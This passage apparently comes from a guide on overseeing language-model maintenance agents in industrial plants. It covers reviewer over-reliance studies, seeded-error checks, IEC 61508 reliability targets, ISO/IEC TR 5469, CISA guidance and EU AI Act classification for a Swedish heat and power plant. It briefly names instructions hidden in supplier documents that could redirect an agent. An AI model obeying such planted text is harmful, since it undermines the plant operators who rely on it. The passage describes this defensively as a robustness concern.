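Sorting findings by confidence saves time, but technicians never see the confident mistakes, and the cases they do see may be the hardest. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, and people working without help answered 19% of those 76 correctly. Handing uncertain cases to people therefore doesn't guarantee a right answer. A plant that uses automatic dispatch should also send reviewers a random sample of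 the confident findings and "healthy" verdicts, which nobody would otherwise check.

The power to stop matters most when an agent can act. Chemical Processing reports that Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise plan agents that can recommend or initiate corrective actions, while staff keep control of critical decisions. If an agent acts within seconds, a supervisor who notices a mistake can usually prevent only the next one, so consequential actions need approval beforehand. Someone must also take over the monitoring when the agent stops. (The EU AI Act adds legal duties of oversight for some systems.)

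### Whether people catch wrong advice

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) depends on the assumption that operators will believe a well-written but wrong explanation. The paper acknowledges that nobody tested this in its setting and suggests that a study with about ten participants would help. The recent experiments described here were in medicine, education, law and other fields, not in control rooms, maintenance or inspection, so their numbers are only a rough guide to results in a plant.

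*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites older evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks, where people acted on wrong advice from automated systems and missed problems the systems failed to flag. Such misses are especially relevant to anomaly detection, because operators may stop looking for faults themselves.

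In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, which corrected 29 wrong judgements and overturned 38 right ones. The paper reports an over-reliance rate of about 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include cases where the advice was correct, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

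Explanations do not necessarily help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI's label was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and crowd workers 76%. People who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on these questions. Wrong suggestions did harm whether they came as labels, written reasons or highlighted text. When the AI gave only written reasons, tutors did not do significantly better than crowd workers. An agent's fluent explanation of why a bearing is failing should therefore not count as a safeguard.

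Court reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets with the general public. Participants accepted wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A plant with similar reviewers would lose more from ignoring correct warnings than from accepting wrong advice.

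Expertise and a stake in the outcome probably explain some of these differences. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-reliance and four without. All four studies without it used experts on tasks that matched their work, and over-reliance was much weaker in the three of the other nine that did the same. Maintenance technicians are experts on their own machines, which is a good reason to have them review findings, but they may still become less careful if they have to approve dozens per shift.

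### Judging first, and planting errors

One remedy is to show the technician the signal without the agent's conclusion, record the technician's verdict, and only then reveal the agent's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used this order in its experiments to measure over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions for which people gave up their own answer. The method reduces the agent's influence on the technician's first judgment, but the agent can still influence the final decision. The medical experts also judged first, and still switched to wrong advice 38 times. Judging first could also make people cling to their initial answer and reject good advice. The method takes almost as long as diagnosing the fault without an agent, so a plant would probably reserve it for costly decisions and a random sample of the rest.

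A simpler change is to make findings easy to reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If a technician can approve a finding with one tap but must fill in a form to reject it, the software encourages over-reliance. Letting the technician choose from a short list of reasons, such as "wrong machine" or "bad signal", would still give the plant useful data.

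A supervisor can measure how vigilant reviewers are by seeding the real findings with ones known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. Suppose they reject 14 of 20, or 70%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 88%. If 10% of the agent's real findings are wrong and reviewers catch those at the same rate, about 3% of its findings are wrong but approved. The seeded errors must resemble real ones, because obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are. They should also include "healthy" verdicts on machines with known faults. Staff should know that the test exists, and the supervisor must withdraw each seeded finding before anyone works on a machine because of it.

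### After deployment

Many plants could easily count overrides, the findings that reviewers reject, but the count alone is a poor measure of how accurate the agent or the reviewers are. Suppose the agent produces 200 findings in three months and reviewers reject 20. Later repairs and inspections show that 21 findings were wrong, and that reviewers had rejected 12 of these. They accepted nine of the 21 wrong findings (43%) and rejected eight of the 179 right ones (4%). Perfect reviewers would have the same override rate of 10% if the agent produced 20 wrong findings out of 200. The plant has to follow up on both accepted and rejected findings to tell these situations apart.

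Missed faults need a separate search because they leave no finding to review. After every breakdown, someone should look up the agent's last verdict on that machine and the date the signal first changed. Randomly inspecting machines that the agent called healthy can reveal faults earlier. If 60 such inspections find no faults, up to about 5% of the machines called healthy could still be faulty (a one-sided 95% bound).

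The data can also change while the agent stays the same. Kim, Sim and colleagues, in *AEGIS*, describe an anomaly-detection platform from LG AI Research that alerts experts when the share of anomalies exceeds a set limit. An expert can then request tests for data drift. One of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares old and new readings:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of readings at or below x, and D is the largest difference in F(x) between the two periods. If 80% of last year's temperature readings were at or below 30 degrees but only 50% of this month's are, D is at least 0.3. The platform recommends whether to update the detector but rebuilds it only when the expert asks.

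Kim and colleagues report no test of how well this works. Their alert triggers when the detector finds too many anomalies, so it would not trigger if the detector stopped finding any. A plant should also set a lower limit on the number of anomalies. Before approving a rebuild, the expert has to find out why the data changed. In Kim and colleagues' example, the cause is warmer surroundings, so retraining makes sense. If the cause is a worn bearing, the expert should refuse the rebuild and have the bearing replaced.

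Replacing an agent's language model calls for a new test even if nothing else changes. At Infineon, the standard instructions worked with Mixtral, but Llama 3 models kept generating text when they should have stopped to wait for a tool's result. This broke the agent's loop until the developers reworded the instructions. That failure was easy to see, but a new model could also misread a sensor name or unit that the old one handled correctly. One of the companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied needed earlier model versions to stay available so that it could reproduce old results, which made their availability something to settle in its vendor contracts.

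A plant can keep a fixed set of past cases with confirmed causes, including healthy machines and faulty sensors, and run the old and new versions of the agent on it several times each. It should compare the results case by case. If the new version solves five more bearing cases but fails five gearbox cases that the old one solved, the gearbox technicians need to know before the plant deploys it.

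## Safety standards and official guidance for plant control systems

Rerunning past cases can show that a new version of an agent does worse than the old one. Showing that an agent is reliable enough for a safety function takes far more evidence, because the permitted failure rates are very low. Engineers usually take those rates from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. According to Ladkin (2008), the British Health and Safety Executive uses the standard to judge whether a system has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which English law requires.

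### How IEC 61508 sets a reliability target

A safety function under IEC 61508 protects against one specific hazardous event. For the cooling-water pump, it might be a trip that cuts the motor's power when vibration becomes dangerous. The trip spends most of its life waiting, so what matters is the chance that it fails when the pump needs it. Engineers call each such occasion a demand and the average chance of failure PFDavg (average probability of failure on demand). Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* gives the target as

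PFDavg = h / d

where d is the number of demands a year and h is the number of accidents a year that the plant can tolerate. If vibration becomes dangerous once in ten years and the plant can tolerate one accident in 1,000 years, the trip may fail on at most 1 in 100 demands.

The standard groups these targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). PR electronics, a manufacturer, lists the bands as follows:

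| Level | PFDavg (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Low demand means at most one demand a year, as Pepperl+Fuchs, another manufacturer, explains. The pump's trip belongs in that column.

A relay in the trip can stick without anyone noticing. Staff look for such hidden failures with a proof test, for example by simulating dangerous vibration and checking that the motor stops. Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ and a test every T years finds all of them. Each failure then stays hidden for T/2 on average, so PFDavg is roughly λT/2. With one hidden failure per 100 years and a yearly test, PFDavg is 0.005, in the SIL 2 band. If the plant tests every four years instead, PFDavg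 rises to 0.02 and the trip drops to SIL 1. The 61508 Association (2024), an industry group, teaches the standard's simplified formulas for calculating PFDavg.

### Why the development process counts as evidence

The λT/2 formula applies to parts that fail at random, not to software errors. If the trip's code compares inches per second with a limit in millimetres per second, the comparison will be wrong on every demand, however often staff test the relay. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, meaning one with a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing, procedures or documentation.

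Testing finds a systematic failure only if a test triggers it. A review of the specification could find the missing unit before anyone writes the code. The draft of the standard's software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), therefore sets requirements for the specification, design, coding, module tests, validation and later modifications. According to ABB's *SIL Methodology*, a company can show that it has reached its target level only with evidence from the whole safety lifecycle, starting with the hazard assessment.

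Evidence about how software was developed is indirect, and a careful team can still write faulty software. But this evidence covers errors that a practical number of tests would probably miss. For a language model, much of it is missing. Nobody wrote a specification of how the model should treat a vibration reading, and a plant that rents the model from a provider usually can't inspect how it was trained.

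### AI inside and outside the safety function

ISO and IEC addressed this problem in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. In ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the committee notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The full text is also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition. It offers an example of a classification based on what the AI does. The pump examples here are added:

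| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A neural network that decides when to trip the pump |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A diagnostic check on the trip's sensor |
| B1, B2 | A tool for developing the safety system | A model that helps write the trip's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | An agent whose maintenance advice changes how often the pump needs the trip |
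| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect | An agent that writes energy reports from copied data |

A second scale describes how well engineers can assess the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, and Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, the committee knew of no adequate methods when it published the report. Deep-learning models usually fall into Class II or III. A general-purpose language model probably belongs in Class III, because the plant's engineers can neither specify its behaviour in detail nor link its training data to the plant's hazards.

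If so, the report offers no accepted way to justify using the agent at any level from A1 to C. At level D, engineers can apply existing safety standards, because the separation keeps the agent's errors from affecting the safety function. A maintenance agent is hard to keep at level D, because it can affect the safety function even without a connection to it.

TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements, which the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to add. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool. DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as the requirements, to be read together with the applicable safety standards. Part 2 contains guidance and Part 3 contains examples. All three parts were still listed as projects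 in May 2026, and ISO/IEC had closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April.

IEC 61508 is also under revision, but the second edition, from 2010, is still the published one. The final vote on Part 2 of the third edition is due to close on 13 November 2026, according to a catalogue entry for the IEC draft, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The BSI catalogue lists ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), as current, but that report contains no requirements.

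### What the security agencies advise

Nine government agencies from seven countries published more direct advice on 3 December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) takes its short name here from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and the other partners. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties. (The EU AI Act has its own rules on which systems count as high-risk.)

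The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. The wording does not specify what counts as a safety decision. Tripping the pump clearly does, and postponing the trip's proof test should probably count too, because it changes the chance that the trip works.

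The agencies hold people responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use. They advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They also want operators to keep the skills to run equipment by hand and to check AI output against other evidence, such as readings from a separate sensor or their own observations.

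CISA and its partners advise plants to set thresholds at which they return to conventional automation or manual operation. Staff should know in advance how to bypass or replace the AI, and the plant should add these steps to its existing safety and incident procedures. Staff also need to practice them regularly, because returning to manual inspection may take weeks rather than minutes if nobody has inspected a pump without the agent for two years.

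The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, with one-way transfer where the data enter business networks. The AI then has no permanent connection into the control network that an attacker could use. One-way transfer also prevents the agent from changing a trip limit by mistake, but it can't stop bad advice from reaching the plant through a person, such as a planner who cancels an inspection because the agent called a pump healthy.

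### What a perfect test score can prove

Could a plant simply test an agent until it had proved the failure rate low enough? Suppose the agent fails on an unknown share p of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. A perfect score on the 141 tasks of AssetOpsBench would therefore support only a failure rate below about 2%, which, taken at face value, would fall in the SIL 1 band. To show a rate below 1%, the upper limit of SIL 2, the agent would need about 300 trials without a failure. It would need about 3,000 for SIL 3 (0.1%) and about 30,000 for SIL 4 (0.01%).

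A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so reaching 0.1% would take about 4,700 trials. If an LLM judge misses one failure in five at random, reaching 0.1% takes 3,750 trials with no reported failures. Since a low-demand function has at most one real demand a year, nearly all of these trials would have to come from simulations or old records.

The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the demands the agent will face. Benchmarks use tasks chosen to cover different skills and have gradable answers, so the mix rarely matches a plant's. TR 5469 likewise states that a statistical bound on errors holds only if the test data are similar enough to the data in use.

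An invented example shows how much the mix of test tasks can matter. An agent passes all 3,000 tasks, of which 30 involve a faulty sensor. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% for the whole set, but about 10% for the faulty-sensor tasks alone. If half of the plant's real demands involve a faulty sensor, the test results are consistent with an overall failure rate of almost 5%. Testers can include more of the rare, dangerous cases, as the technical report suggests, but they must then weight the results by how often each case occurs in the plant.

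Trials can also depend on one another. If a tester makes 3,000 tasks by changing names and dates in 100 templates, an agent that misunderstands one template may fail all 30 tasks made from it. In the worst case there are only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%. Repeated runs of one task are not independent trials either.

### Why an update can void the evidence

The results of the 3,000 trials apply only to the exact combination of language model, instructions and tools tested. With conventional software, engineers can often show that a change affects only one module and repeat only that module's tests. TR 5469 explains that this is difficult with machine learning because training data added to reduce one risk can affect how the model handles others, and engineers cannot test each effect separately.

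After a model update, it is therefore safest to assume that the count restarts from zero. The plant can rerun the same 3,000 tasks if nobody has used them to adjust the new version. Otherwise it needs new tasks.

Keeping the old model version available by contract preserves the evidence, but only until the plant installs different pumps or changes its process.

### An agent that advises and a trip that acts

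Given these limits, the usual solution is to keep the agent out of the safety function. For the pump, the two chains look like this:

```
Advice:      pump sensors -> one-way copy -> agent -> engineer -> work order
Protection:  trip's own sensor -> safety controller -> motor breaker -> pump stops
```

The protection chain works even if the agent is wrong, slow or switched off. Engineers can certify the chain under IEC 61508 without proving anything about the language model.

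The agent and the trip need separate sensors as well as separate wiring. If they share a vibration sensor and it drifts, the agent will report the pump as healthy and the trip won't act. The agent also must not be able to change the trip's limit, switch the trip off for maintenance or record a proof test as complete.

Some plant operators will want an agent to adjust equipment directly, for example by changing a pump's speed. TR 5469 describes two arrangements for such cases. A conventional supervisor can restrict the AI's commands to a safe range, or it can switch to a conventional backup controller when it detects a problem. Both arrangements have to allow for delay. A heavy pump keeps turning after the command to slow down, so a supervisor that waits until the speed reaches the limit acts too late. Very tight limits are safer but may remove most of the benefit of using AI.

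### When a missed warning delays maintenance

The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. The opposite error, a failure that the AI doesn't predict, is more dangerous if staff have stopped looking for failures themselves. The plan could meet its success measures, which include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, for years before such a failure occurs.

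The agent can affect the pump's accident rate in two ways, even with no connection to the trip. Its missed warnings let more bearings deteriorate until the trip has to act, which raises d. Its advice can also lead staff to postpone the trip's own proof test, which raises PFDavg. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the accident rate as d × PFDavg. The figures below are invented, apart from the PFDavg values, which come from the proof-test example:

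| Situation | Demands a year | PFDavg | Accidents a year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspections, yearly proof test | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Agent misses warnings | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 670 years |
| Proof test every four years | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 500 years |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 170 years |

In the second row, the plant misses its target of one accident in 1,000 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before and still meets SIL 2. Certifying the trip separately is therefore not enough to justify using the agent. The multiplication also assumes that demands and trip failures are independent. If one neglected maintenance job causes both, the true accident rate will be higher than the table shows.

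The agent's usage level depends on what the plant does with its advice. TR 5469 gives changing the demand rate as an example of level C, but according to a note, this level includes AI that provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping risk acceptable. An agent that only supplements routine inspections fits that description. If the plant cancels the inspections because it has the agent, a missed warning can be critical, and engineers should arguably assess the agent as part of the plant's protection. They have no accepted method for doing this with a language model.

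The simplest remedy is to let the agent bring maintenance forward but never postpone it. If the agent misses a warning, the pump still gets its routine inspection, and the accident rate stays close to what it was before. This gives up some of the savings, since much of the appeal of predictive maintenance is doing fewer routine jobs. It also works only if technicians keep doing the inspections properly, even when the agent has already classified the pump as healthy.

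A plant that wants those savings can calculate the accident rate as if the agent never gave a warning. Suppose that without routine inspections the pump would need its trip every two years. To have no more than one accident in 1,000 years, the plant would need a PFDavg of at most 0.002. With the same relay, staff would have to run the proof test about every five months instead of every year. The plant would then meet its target even if the agent missed every fault, though breakdowns would still cost money.

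The plant should also check the demand rate it assumed. One pump with a demand every ten years provides almost no information, but 50 similar pumps should have about five demands a year in total. If the trips act 15 times in a year, missed warnings are one possible cause, and the plant should return to routine inspections while it investigates. It should do the same if the agent's regular report fails to arrive, because a crashed agent raises no warnings and is easily mistaken for one that has found nothing wrong.

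## The EU AI Act applied to a heat and power plant

Under the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, replacing routine inspections with an agent can also change the agent's legal status. Most of the Act's duties concern AI systems that it classes as high-risk. For an agent that monitors plant equipment, the classification depends largely on whether it is a "safety component", a term that EU lawmakers redefined in July 2026.

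The Dåva plant near Umeå, in northern Sweden, is a useful test case. According to *Umeå’s CHP Plant Sets New Standard in Turning Waste into Power*, a profile from the UN climate-technology network CTCN, the municipal company Umeå Energi owns the plant, which generates heat and electricity almost entirely from waste. The company and Umeå University are developing a system to predict boiler leaks there. The project has SEK 2.01 million in funding and runs from September 2025 to August 2027, according to Vinnova's *A Trustworthy Decision Support System for Energy Management at Umeå Energi* (2025). The system builds on existing prediction models, and the researchers are turning plant staff's knowledge into structured models whose reasoning people can follow step by step.

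Neither partner has reported using a language-model agent. This section therefore examines a hypothetical agent that reads Dåva's boiler data, writes and runs the analysis, and warns operators of possible leaks.

### Is every AI system at Dåva high-risk?

In Umeå University's *Umeå first city in Sweden to use responsible AI* (2026), Rachele Carli, the project's legal expert, says that all AI systems at Dåva are automatically high-risk because it is a safety-critical facility. Elektroniktidningen repeated the claim without attributing it to her. The claim is wrong as a general statement, because the Act classifies a system by what its provider intends it to do. A program that drafts the plant's newsletter, for example, is not high-risk just because it runs there.

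The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. Under Article 6(1), a system qualifies if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Under Article 6(2), a system qualifies if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other services. Dåva supplies both heating and electricity, so point 2 covers its sector, but the agent would qualify only if it were intended as a safety component.

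McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, explains that under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk under point 2 only if the company using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one plant and not at another. The project's public accounts do not say whether Umeå Energi has this designation. It would be risky for a plant to treat its agent as not high-risk only because the company lacks the designation, since the condition does not appear in the wording of point 2. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

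Carli made her statement in February 2026, before the draft guidelines and the July amendments. Designing the leak system to meet the high-risk rules may still be sensible, because adding logs and test records later is harder.

### What counts as a safety component

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or whose failure or malfunction endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, convenience, quality control and similar purposes do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

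The provider determines the intended purpose, but not by a disclaimer alone, because the Act also takes account of the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. In public descriptions of Dåva, Umeå Energi's project manager talks about gaining time, avoiding unplanned shutdowns and securing the delivery of heat, which mainly concern availability. According to the project description published by Vinnova, however, the system should also enhance operational safety. A provider that used that phrase for a leak-predicting agent would find it harder to argue that the agent had no safety purpose.

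The definition also covers danger to property, which includes the boiler that a leak would damage. Read broadly, it could therefore apply to almost any tool that prevents breakdowns. However, the amending regulation was meant to narrow the definition, and according to its recitals, an AI system does not have a safety function merely because it is built into a regulated product.

### The case for and against

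The Commission's draft examples, published in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, include several systems that resemble the agent:

| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection in power-grid data | Yes | It supports decisions on critical functions, such as shutdown procedures |
| Detection of heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | A missed object could leave people on a collapsing bridge |
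| Predictive maintenance of gas pipelines | No | It does not control safety functions, and separate safety systems keep working |
| Warnings of impending power outages | No | It is one precaution among several, and an operator decides what to do |
| Patrol robots in heating plants | No | They can detect problems but cannot intervene |

The best argument for classifying the agent as high-risk comes from the draft's list of safety functions. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, the list includes detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if left unaddressed. A boiler leak fits this description well. Escaping high-pressure steam can injure people and cut into neighbouring tubes. If the agent wrongly reports that a boiler is sound, operators may keep it running.

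On the other hand, the agent only advises. If the boiler's safety valves and automatic trips work independently and staff continue their inspections, the agent closely resembles the gas-pipeline tool. A missed warning would then leave the plant less time to respond, but other safeguards would remain.

The examples do not separate the two positions consistently. The patrol robots are outside the high-risk category because they only detect problems, but the bridge system is high-risk and also only detects problems. Anomaly detection for power grids appears on both lists. It is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when it only gives a human operator more information. A leak warning does both, because the operator who receives it has to decide whether to shut down the boiler.

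An agent that only adds early warnings to existing inspections and protection is therefore probably not high-risk, although the grid example leaves real doubt. It probably becomes high-risk if the plant uses its "no leak" verdicts to postpone inspections or keep a suspect boiler in service. A wrong verdict could then endanger people, which is enough to make the agent a safety component.

Such a change of use can also shift legal responsibility. If the plant turns a general maintenance agent into a high-risk system, Article 25 treats the plant as the system's new provider. The original provider must normally supply documentation and explain known failure modes, but the amended article exempts it if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The plant could then have to give the authorities evidence about an agent whose maker has no duty to help, so it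 should check the contract for such an exclusion before extending the agent's role.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions, and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else makes.

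The condition about deviations concerns human decisions rather than sensor readings, so it might cover a tool that checks whether operators handled similar leaks consistently. The preparatory-task condition fits the agent better, because an engineer assesses the agent's warning before acting. But a warning that regularly leads to a shutdown materially influences the decision.

McCann FitzGerald expect the exceptions to matter little for critical infrastructure, because a system that directly protects it does more than a narrow supporting task. For the leak agent, the argument that it is not a safety component is therefore stronger than any of the exceptions. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment before the system goes into service and register the system. Neither step is required under that article if the system falls outside Annex III, though the provider would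 still be wise to record its reasoning in case an authority disagrees.

### Which date applies

If the agent is high-risk under point 2 of Annex III, the duties apply from 2 December 2027, which is the relevant date for the hypothetical agent at Dåva. The later date, 2 August 2028, is for systems that are high-risk through the product route. It could apply if a manufacturer supplied the agent as a safety component of a new boiler, because boilers can fall under EU rules for pressure equipment. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), both dates are fixed regardless of when the technical standards are ready.

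The Dåva project ends in August 2027, so its system could enter service before the duties start. A high-risk system already in service on 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, and it is unclear whether a municipal energy company counts as one. A language-model agent may not stay exempt for long, because replacing the underlying model could reasonably count as a significant change, and the plant may have to replace it if the supplier withdraws it.

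The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, would set the duties instead if the AI were a safety component of a machine, such as a system that stops a fuel crane when someone walks into its path. As corrected, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The July amendments moved machinery into Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the AI Act still determines whether such a system is high-risk, but most of its other rules no longer apply directly. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. An agent that reads boiler data and advises operators is not part of a machine just because there are pumps and conveyors nearby.

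### The duties and the evidence for them

If the agent is high-risk, the Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If Umeå Energi commissioned the agent and put it into service under its own name to use on its own boilers, it would be both.

Under Article 9, the provider has to manage risks throughout the agent's life, including those from foreseeable misuse. The main evidence is a risk file that lists each possible failure, the measure against it and the test of that measure. For Dåva, the file should cover missed leaks, readings from the wrong boiler and a crash that operators mistake for an absence of leaks. It should also cover operators who start treating "no warning" as proof that a boiler is sound. The provider must set its test measures and thresholds in advance,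 so the file needs dates showing that the provider chose them before seeing the results.

Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider would have to show which boilers and fuels the records cover, how many leaks they include, who confirmed each leak and where readings are missing. Data from boilers that burn clean wood may not suit a boiler that burns waste, because corrosion and deposits differ.

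These rules apply in full to a leak predictor trained on plant data. They cover only the test data of a system that does not use techniques that involve training a model. It is less clear how they apply when a provider builds an agent from a rented language model and trains nothing itself. The language model was trained, but the agent's provider usually cannot inspect the training data. Article 25 requires a written agreement with the model's supplier that specifies the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That agreement would be part of the evidence, and a supplier that refuses to sign one is a poor choice for this job.

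Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. The provider should be able to reconstruct any past warning from the trace, including the sensor names, time range, code, model version and result. "No leak" verdicts need the same record. Both provider and deployer must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A plant that opens its boiler for inspection only once a year should keep them longer, or it may delete a verdict before anyone can check it.

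Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the agent be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its findings and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much. Having someone approve each warning is therefore not enough. As evidence, the provider could present the operator screens, the override procedure and the results of a trial in which operators received some wrong findings. Such a trial would be useful because experiments in other fields show that reviewers often miss wrong findings. The plant would add its plan for monitoring the boiler without the agent.

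Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but sets no minimum score and does not use the failure-rate targets of functional-safety standards. The provider has to declare in the instructions the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A plant probably has few past leaks to test on, so the instructions should give the number of leaks tested next to the detection rate, along with the warning time and the number of false alarms per month.

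To check robustness, the provider could repeat the tests with missing readings and a drifting flow meter, and run the agent several times on the same data. Article 15 also covers cybersecurity, which for a language-model agent should include protection against text meant to redirect it, such as instructions hidden in a supplier's document. If the agent also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the relevant conditions there, the amended AI Act treats the cybersecurity requirement as met.

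The provider puts these results into the technical documentation and runs a quality management system. It then checks its own compliance, because systems under point 2 of Annex III do not need an outside assessor. The amended Act includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies for which assessors can seek approval, but this does not mean that an outside assessor must check the leak agent. An authority might not see the evidence unless it asks for it, perhaps after an accident.

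As deployer, the plant has duties under Article 26 even if it bought a fully documented agent:

| Duty | Evidence from the plant |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Operating procedures that match the agent's approved use |
| Assign competent people to oversight | Training records and written authority to override or stop the agent |
| Use suitable input data, where the plant controls it | Sensor calibration records and a list of equipment changes |
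| Monitor the agent and respond to risks | Records of missed leaks, reports to the provider and authority, and any suspension of use |
| Inform workers and their representatives | A notice dated before the agent enters service |

A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident and must be reported within two days. The plant would not have to carry out the Act's fundamental-rights impact assessment, because Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure. The provider and deployer must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, even if the agent is not high-risk.

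### Standards and guidance at the end of 2026

A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The only such standard for the AI Act so far is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management under Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standard does not specify how accurate a leak predictor must be or how to test an operator's ability to override it.

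The remaining standards were still in development in October 2026, according to *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ* in the Cypriot outlet Politis, which cites a note by the European Parliament's research service. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asks the Commission to address how those bodies work. Providers can comply without harmonised standards, but they have to justify their own choice of tests and thresholds.

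The guidance on classification is also still a draft, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), published on 12 November. The Commission released the draft in May, two months before lawmakers adopted the new definition of a safety component, so the final version may treat predictive maintenance differently. A provider that relies on the gas-pipeline example should review its classification when the final guidelines appear. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring high-risk systems after deployment, which could leave providers only three months before the duties begin.
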